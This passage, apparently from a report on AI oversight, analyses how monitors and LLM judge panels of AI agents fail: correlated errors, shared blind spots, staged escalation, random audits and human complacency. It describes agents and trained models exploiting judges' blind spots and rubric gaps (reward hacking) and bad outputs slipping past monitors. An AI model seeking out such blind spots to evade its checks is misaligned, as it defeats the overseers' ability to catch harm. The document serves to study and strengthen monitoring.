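None of these failures requires a disloyal monitor. The monitors' miss rates rose because the outputs they checked changed. The judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* and the DeepMind study were frozen, so training could not have taught them to collude, and the arithmetic checker was ordinary software with no motives.

A monitor can be wrong about an agent's work without cooperating with the agent. If a capable agent deliberately sought out a loyal monitor's blind spots, the monitor's average miss rate could become irrelevant. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be able to manipulate a judge, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

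### Measuring misses by kind

Developers can detect some systematic errors by calculating a separate miss rate for each kind of bad output. Machine-learning researchers often report the result for the worst group alongside the average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, weights its average by group size and notes that this makes differences between groups harder to see. In the example at the start of this section, both monitors have an average miss rate of 5%, but their worst-group miss rates are 5% and 100%.

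The worst-group rate also limits how far the average can rise. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical predictions, explains that the worst possible mix of groups consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. If a monitor's miss rates on three known kinds are 2%, 4% and 15%, changing the mix of those kinds cannot raise its average miss rate above 15%.

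This limit assumes that the miss rate within each kind stays the same, which may not be true if the kinds are broad. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, every bad output was a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, yet the miss rates rose sharply. Narrower kinds would help but need more data. If a test has 1,000 bad outputs spread evenly over 50 kinds, it has only 20 of each. A monitor that catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14% for that kind.

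Developers should also repeat the measurements as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, as well as results by category. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check during training, in which a stronger judge from another model family regrades a set of outputs every 20 steps. If one judge is always harsher by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap is a warning sign. The stronger judge can also be wrong, particularly if the two judges share a blind spot.

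How often an agent produces each kind of fault also matters. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies that frequency by the judge's miss rate for the same kind of fault. In the 12 main training runs where the model came to exploit an error, it always exploited the kind with the highest product first. The miss rate alone identified that kind in only six of them. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited, since the more accurate of two related judges was exploited in all three runs and the other in only one.

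These measurements cannot cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought to label. *Change is Hard* (2023) points out that without group labels, worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy. A monitor's only classes are bad and acceptable outputs, so without group labels its developers could measure only the overall miss rate and false alarm rate.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) instead considers every possible group above a minimum size. For a monitor, simple arithmetic gives a rough limit. If the monitor misses a fraction e of the bad outputs in a test, and one kind makes up a share s of them, its miss rate for that kind is at most e/s. With an average miss rate of 5%, a kind that makes up 20% of the bad outputs can have a miss rate of at most 25%, but the monitor could miss every example of a kind that makes up 5% or less. The test gives no limit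 for a kind it does not contain.

A better judge does not solve this problem if it works from an incomplete list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with a strong judge scoring its answers against a list of criteria. Other strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the list, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training had improved what the list covered and worsened qualities it left out, such as factual precision and relevance. Similarly, a monitor could have a low miss rate for every fault on its developers' list and still pass a fault they left out.

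## Combining several monitors

Developers worried about one monitor's mistakes can run several and let them vote. The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern terms. The theorem concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

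Accuracy rises quickly as monitors are added. If each monitor is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, a vote of nine 90%, and a vote of 25 about 98%.

Independence is hard to achieve, even when monitors vote separately. Two monitors that never see each other's verdicts may still read the same misleading comment in the code, or have learned the same misconception from similar training data. Such influences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common causes, usually make errors positively correlated, so if one monitor is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

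Voting can also make a blind spot worse. The theorem assumes voters are right more often than not, and monitors that meet this condition overall may not meet it for a particular kind of fault. If nine monitors each catch only 30% of date faults, independently, a majority vote will catch only about 10%.

### Effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

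effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A correlation of 0 means that two judges' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a correlation of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. The formula comes from survey statistics. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n, while the average of k correlated votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula.

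Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

The nine judges were equivalent to little more than two independent ones. The next table shows how the number of effective votes changes with panel size and the correlation between judges.

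| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If the correlation φ is above zero, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ. At a correlation of 0.1, going from nine judges to 100 still nearly doubles the number, but at the 0.391 that Kohli measured, a company with nine monitors would gain almost nothing from adding 91 more like them. Li, Yu and Li (2026) confirmed this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, where 32 judges provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on samples from the same three datasets that Kohli used. A different panel of 32 provided 1.68 when identifying toxic comments.

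These figures depend on what researchers count as an error. Li and colleagues also compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of human opinion. By those measures, the same 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.3 to 6.5 human annotators, depending on the measure and the dataset.

The number of effective votes doesn't measure accuracy, but knowing how correlated the errors are helps developers predict how accurate a panel will be. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries in which one model votes several times. Predictions of accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than one point when they took the measured correlation into account.

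### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli's datasets contain short language puzzles. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. The table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of the best single judge, and with the simulated accuracy of judges that have the same individual error patterns but err independently.

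| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a margin that could be due to chance. On the other two datasets, eight weaker judges outvoted the best one often enough that the panel did worse than that judge alone.

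A developer who treats a panel's unanimous verdict as near-certain can overestimate its reliability. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. One method gives more weight to judges with a good record, and another estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement among the judges. The best stable result closed about 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which chooses weights to cancel out shared errors, closed 21% of the gap on another dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

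Accuracy could in principle have been higher, because at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items. But the votes alone don't show which judge to believe.

Changing the prompt didn't help either. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

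One weakness of the study is that Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each item. Where people were closely divided, the minority answer may have been defensible, but nine judges giving it would have counted as nine correlated errors. This probably explains part of the result but not most of it. The panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a human majority.

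The puzzles are also very different from code review, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ there. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges assessed 3,241 programs written by other models, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.28. By Kohli's formula, those seven judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, which is slightly better than on the language puzzles but still far fewer than seven.

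### When two monitors miss the same fault

The effect of correlation is easier to see with two monitors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. The equivalent in monitoring is two monitors passing the same bad output, and because they agree, nobody has a reason to check it again.

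The rate of false agreement follows from each monitor's miss rate and the correlation between their misses. Let E₁ be 1 when the first monitor misses a bad output and 0 when it catches it, and let p₁ be its miss rate. Define E₂ and p₂ in the same way for the second monitor. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

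FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that two independent monitors would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The table applies the formula to monitors with miss rates of 10% and 5%.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Better monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
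| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

If the monitors' errors were independent, adding the weaker monitor would reduce undetected faults from 5% to 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%, five times as many. At the maximum correlation, the weaker monitor misses everything that the better one misses, so it adds nothing. The individual miss rates are the same in every row, so developers can't tell from testing a second monitor alone how much it would help.

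### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labelled examples, which are scarce for harmful actions. Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

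The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor. The true rate of false agreement can be higher than this floor but not lower. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The false-agreement rate is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so identifying the shared error requires labels. For example, if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth.

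A developer could apply this to monitors by asking two of them, in separate conversations, whether a piece of code contains a security flaw and whether it is free of security flaws. The method fails if the claims aren't exact opposites. For example, "this code is safe" and "this code contains a backdoor" could both be false.

In tests of 15 open models, the floor revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. It would reveal much less for models that rarely contradict themselves. Two consistent monitors with the same misconception would have a floor near zero, so a low floor isn't evidence that they share few errors.

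### Different developers, similar mistakes

One way to make monitors more independent is to choose them from different companies. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this reduced correlation but hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. The researchers took most of these measurements with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether the model treats a claim as true.

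| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula shows why the benefit was so small. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates, which mixing families does not lower. A fairer comparison uses only the three families with more than one model. With the first type of probe, mixing families reduced the part due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, but the part due to individual error rates rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer's choice of models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

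Greater accuracy made more difference. Reading the models with the first type of probe instead of using their written answers lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, even though the errors were no less correlated. This puts panels of trusted monitors at a disadvantage, because trusted models are usually the less accurate ones.

Kohli found a similar pattern among model families. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60.

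Correlation also seems to rise with capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

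Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

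Two weak monitors can share more misses than two stronger ones, even if their errors are less correlated, because weak models make more errors overall. As an invented example, suppose that two weak monitors each miss 30% of bad outputs, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, while two stronger ones each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. About 13% of bad outputs would get past both weak monitors, but only 5.5% would get past both strong ones.

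Similarity also affects how models judge each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers without seeing the solutions, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more capable Llama model. Models were already known to favour their own output, and this result extends that bias to the output of similar models. If several monitors all resemble the untrusted model, they could all be too generous to it.

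### What a panel can still add

A majority vote can score lower than the best single model even when at least one model in the group answers nearly every question correctly. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models and four options, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

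The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 0.75, and majority voting beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the best models. For a developer who doesn't know which model is best, voting is much safer than picking one at random.

Developers often don't know which monitor is best, because finding out requires labelled cases and the answer may change with the task. Kohli's best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, one monitor was far better than another at spotting safety violations but slightly worse at spotting sycophancy and bias.

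A panel of models can sometimes outperform each of its members. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked models whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. The panel consisted of three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The table shows agreement with the annotators on three datasets, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

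| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. It narrowly beat its own best member on two of them. GPT-4's weak results were partly due to the prompt. On Natural Questions, an instruction not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The task was also fairly simple because the judges were given the right answer, which a monitor usually doesn't have.

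Choosing the members carefully can improve a panel. Li and colleagues examined every panel of five or seven judges from their pools of 32. On all four datasets, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two members of that panel was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The swaps helped because the strong judges had largely been giving the same verdicts. However, the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

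A different source of evidence may help more than another model. In the seven-judge experiment, Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, which happened for 16.2% of programs. In those cases, replacing a vote on the majority side raised the panel's overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

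The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so ignoring the judges would have given better results. But the comparison favours the tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set. Such a program must also pass a fifth of the set, so the tests could never wrongly flag a correct program. Tests also don't cover everything a monitor has to judge, such as whether an agent had permission to delete a file.

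The panel made 370 of its 569 errors when at least five of the seven judges agreed. A company that reviewed only close votes would therefore miss about two thirds of the errors.

### Majority or any objection

Instead of deciding by majority, a panel could flag an output whenever any monitor objects. This helps because at least one monitor is often right when the majority is wrong, and an objection can prompt a closer look even if nobody yet knows which monitor to believe. With two monitors, a bad output gets through only if both miss it, so the miss rate under this rule equals the false-agreement rate.

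However, every monitor's false alarms also count. The next table compares the rules for three monitors that each miss 20% of bad outputs and flag 5% of acceptable ones. In the correlated columns, the monitors behave like a single monitor in 40% of cases and err independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.4 between any two of them.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
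|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 14.2% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Any objection | 0.8% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 10.6% |

Correlation hurts the any-objection rule most, raising its miss rate about tenfold. The rule still misses fewer bad outputs than a majority vote, but the majority vote produces fewer false alarms. The majority vote also has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single monitor.

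As with a single monitor, false alarms matter most when harmful actions are rare. If 100 of an agent's million actions are harmful and the monitors' errors are correlated, the any-objection rule would catch about 12 more harmful actions than a single monitor but also raise about 56,000 more false alarms. That would be far too many for people to read, though a further automatic check might be able to handle them.

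Developers can also choose a rule between the two. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Individually, the judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

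That is an improvement, but the panel still missed 69% of the invalid feedback. If most monitors share a tendency to approve, changing the voting rule can only partly correct for it. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four objections was the best threshold, so a company would need its own labelled examples to choose one.

The voting rule must also allow for monitors that fail to return a usable verdict. In this study, 9.7% of verdicts were initially missing, often because a judge had not followed the required format. The majority rule accepted feedback only if eight judges called it valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as an objection. Repairing the data reduced the largest error in the panel's estimates of feedback quality from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The four-objection rule counted only actual objections, so missing verdicts had little effect on it.

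A panel with a low threshold should also be compared with a single strict monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that caught the most invalid feedback, caught 53.5% of it, far more than the panel did with a threshold of four objections. But it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, compared with the panel's 4.5%, so these figures don't show which is better. A company could find out by adjusting the thresholds until its panel and its best single monitor raise the same number of false alarms, then comparing how many bad outputs each one misses.

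## Checking in stages, from a cheap monitor to a human

A panel of monitors reads every action several times, which is wasteful if nearly all the actions are harmless. Developers can instead check actions in stages. A cheap monitor reads everything, a better one reads only what the first flags, and humans decide the remaining cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little computation and rejected the vast majority of examples that didn't contain the object.

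In the earlier example, an agent performs a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. Here we add a hypothetical second monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees, independently of the first, and wrongly confirms 10% of the first monitor's false alarms. The last column assumes that a person spends five minutes reading each action they review.

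| Stage | Harmful actions left | Harmless actions left | Share harmful | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 83,333 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| Confirmed by the second | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% | 90 |

The pair catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the harmful actions, fewer than the first monitor catches alone. But the human has about a ninth as much to read, and one in 13 of the actions they read is harmful instead of one in 112.

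The 10% figure for false alarms assumes some overlap between the two monitors' errors. If the second monitor also flags 1% of all harmless actions, and its false alarms are independent of the first's, it will confirm only about 100 of the first monitor's 9,999 false alarms. A correlation of only 0.09 raises that to 1,000. At 0.39, the correlation Kohli measured among judges of language puzzles, it would confirm about 4,000. Correlated misses don't cause the same harm here, because an action that both monitors would have missed still counts as only one miss.

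Checking in stages can greatly reduce computing costs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18. At those prices, checking all million actions with GPT-6 would cost about $12,200. If JEV checked every action and GPT-6 checked only the 10,089 flagged ones, the total would be about $167. Both totals could be higher in practice, because real actions may be longer than the texts in that study.

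Human time is usually scarcer than computing power, so it often determines the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that developers should set the false alarm rate according to how many harmless cases they can review. Some monitors can't meet that rate at any threshold that flags anything. For example, if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless actions, it will flag at least that 3%, which is too many for a team that can review only 1%. A second monitor can help by separating cases that the first one scored equally.

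### What the first stage never passes on

The 10 harmful actions that the first monitor missed never reach the second, so the later stages can't raise the overall catch rate above 90%, however good they are.

*Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of systems that screen web traffic for attacks, shows how much this can matter. JEV read only the 20% of requests that a cheaper first stage ranked most suspicious, and the researchers set its threshold so that the whole system escalated about 5% of harmless traffic. The table gives results for path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve and were missing from the training data.

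| First stage | Attacks that the system escalated |
|---|---|
| None (JEV read everything) | 99% |
| A set of rules that scores how unusual a request is | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| An n-gram model, which looks at short runs of text | 19% |

JEV was the second stage in the last three rows, so the differences between them come from what the first stage didn't pass on to it. Although the rules did well in the table, the system that used them escalated only 73% of a set of recent real exploits, compared with 98% for JEV alone. It caught only 29% of the attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic.

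Developers can reduce such losses by lowering the first monitor's threshold so that it flags more actions. In the million-action example, suppose the first monitor now catches 98 harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. If the second monitor's rates stay the same, the human will receive 88 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones. The human will see seven more harmful actions than before but spend roughly 330 more hours reading. A lower threshold will still miss harmful actions that score zero.

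### Random audits

To find out what the first monitor misses, developers have to look at actions it did not flag. In a random audit, a human or a stronger monitor reads a random sample of those actions.

Random audits catch very few rare harms directly. In the example, 10 of the 989,911 unflagged actions are harmful. A person who read 1,000 of them at random would spend 83 hours and have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. In that time, they could instead read nearly all the confirmed alarms and see about 75 harmful actions.

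A clean audit is also weak evidence that few harmful actions got through. If none of the 1,000 is harmful, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.3% of the unflagged actions are harmful, but that could be nearly 3,000 actions. To lower that limit to 10, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 actions and find none harmful.

Random audits are much better at revealing a large blind spot. If the agent starts making a harmful mistake in 0.5% of its actions and the first monitor never flags it, the number of alarms would not rise and the mistakes would not reach the later stages. But an audit of 1,000 unflagged actions would find about five examples on average, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99%.

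The sample has to include actions that look completely safe, because auditing only those that scored just below the threshold would have missed the login attacks that scored zero. Auditing just below the threshold would find more harmful actions if the monitor ranks actions well, so developers can split their audits between the two groups.

How an auditing budget is spent can matter more than its size. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) compares ways of auditing a stream of cases to detect a rise in risk. In one test, the best method audited about 0.4% of cases before the rise and took an average of 1,225 rounds to detect it, compared with 878 when every case was audited. One method with a fixed auditing rule took about 148,000 rounds, and another had not detected the rise after 200,000, even though both audited slightly more cases beforehand. The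 methods also differed in other settings, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Trust or escalate

In the arrangement described so far, a case moves up a stage when a monitor rates it as suspicious. A monitor could instead pass on the cases where its confidence is low and settle the rest. The developers then need to know how high that confidence must be before they accept a verdict.

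Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and the aim is to agree with the human majority. The method has three steps:

1. Collect a few hundred cases that humans have already judged, run the AI judge on them, and record its verdicts and confidence.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Among the cases that reach it, count how often the judge disagreed with the humans, and calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
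3. Lower the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the rate the developers will tolerate, then go back to the last threshold that passed.

If n cases reach the threshold and the judge disagreed with humans on k of them, the bound is:

largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n cases when the true rate is R, and δ is the risk the developers accept that the guarantee fails. Suppose they will tolerate 10% disagreement and set δ to 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge disagreed on 10 of 200 cases, which gives a bound of about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, it disagreed on 24 of 300. The observed rate is 8%, but the bound is about 10.4%, so the developers keep the threshold at 0.9.

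With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting threshold satisfies:

P(judge agrees with humans | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues also rely on disagreement generally becoming rarer as confidence rises.

The method extends to a series of judges. Developers set the first judge's threshold, then set the second's using only the labelled cases that the first was unsure about, and so on. With three judges and a total δ of 10%, each threshold gets a third of that risk, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. The disagreement rate of the whole series can't exceed that of its worst judge.

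Jung and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in series, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. They measured confidence by showing a judge examples of different people's preferences and averaging its answers, which gave better-calibrated estimates than asking the judge directly.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cases that got a verdict | Runs that met the target | Verdicts that came from GPT-4 |
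|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 56% | 91% | 44% |
| ChatArena (chatbot replies) | 85% | 63% | 91% | 18% |
| Auto-J (chatbot replies) | 80% | 43% | 90% | 29% |

GPT-4 met none of these targets when it had to judge every case. The upper bound was also essential. Without it, when the researchers set GPT-4's threshold by the observed rate of disagreement alone, only 48% to 57% of runs met the target. The method's guarantee also held when the labelled cases and the test cases came from different chatbots.

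Under this guarantee, between 37% and 57% of cases got no verdict from any judge, and a company would have to send those to people or accept them unchecked. They seem to be the harder cases, since human annotators agreed with one another less often on them. For the ChatArena result in the table, where each judge ran five times per case, the series also cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With a single run per case and a target of 80%, it cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4.

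### Later tests and limits

Newer work suggests that the promised success rate is less dependable than these results imply. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four datasets with two series of newer judges, aiming for 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs. The original confidence measure met that target in only two of the eight combinations of dataset and judge series. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, it reached 85% agreement in 47% of runs with one series and 37% with the other.

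Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to cases where higher confidence does not bring higher agreement. They trained a small network to score the judge's confidence instead, which raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but only to 52% and 43% on HH-RLHF, so poorly ordered confidence may not be the whole explanation. If developers fix the list of thresholds in advance, stopping at the first failure should protect the guarantee even when confidence predicts agreement poorly. The main drawback should be more undecided cases.

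The problem gets worse when a judge chooses among many options, because it has to divide its confidence among them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first narrow the options to a shortlist that very probably contains the human favourite, then let the judge choose from it only if it is confident enough. If each step is 95% reliable, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90% agreement with the human. This guarantee also requires the shortlist to be at least as reliable when the judge is confident as when it is not. A monitor that sorts actions into 20 kinds of violation could face the same difficulty.

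*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports tests of escalation between two current models, JEV and GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV escalated 31% to GPT-6, and the two models together were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new and harder sets of questions, JEV escalated 74% of cases, and the two models together matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but cost only a quarter less.

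Escalation can't correct a mistake that the first judge makes with confidence. JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors on pairs of answers. Its confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Every language model in the study performed close to chance on free prose with no reference answer, but was still confident.

A monitor also needs a different guarantee from the one Jung and colleagues provide, which is about agreement with humans. If only 100 actions in a million are harmful, a monitor that passes everything will agree with a perfect human reviewer 99.99% of the time. Developers would have to bound the miss rate separately, using only harmful cases. If a monitor catches all of 45 labelled harmful cases, they can be 90% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. For the same confidence that it is below 1%, the monitor would have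 to catch all of 230. Even then, the result would apply only to harmful actions from the same source as the labelled ones.

Agreement with human labels is also a good measure of a monitor only if the labels are accurate. If the people who label the cases overlook a certain kind of backdoor, a monitor that overlooks it too will appear to be right.

### The human stage

People who work with automated systems make two well-known mistakes. Complacency means checking the system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following its advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their other work competes with monitoring the system. According to the review,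 experts are affected as well as beginners, and simple practice or training doesn't eliminate the problem.

A programmer who approves an agent's commands while doing other work is in this position. The testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones. Staged checking should help, because one in 13 of the actions that reach a human is harmful. But if reviewers recognised only half of the 81 harmful actions that reached them, the system would catch about 40 of the original 100.

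The effect of automation bias depends on how the monitor labels an action. If it labels actions as harmful, a reviewer who always agrees will stop all 81 harmful actions, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. If it labels them as probably fine but needing a signature, the same reviewer will let the harmful actions through. A reviewer may also come to trust the monitor too little, because more than nine in ten of the confirmed alarms are false. After dismissing dozens in a row, the reviewer may dismiss the next one without reading it.

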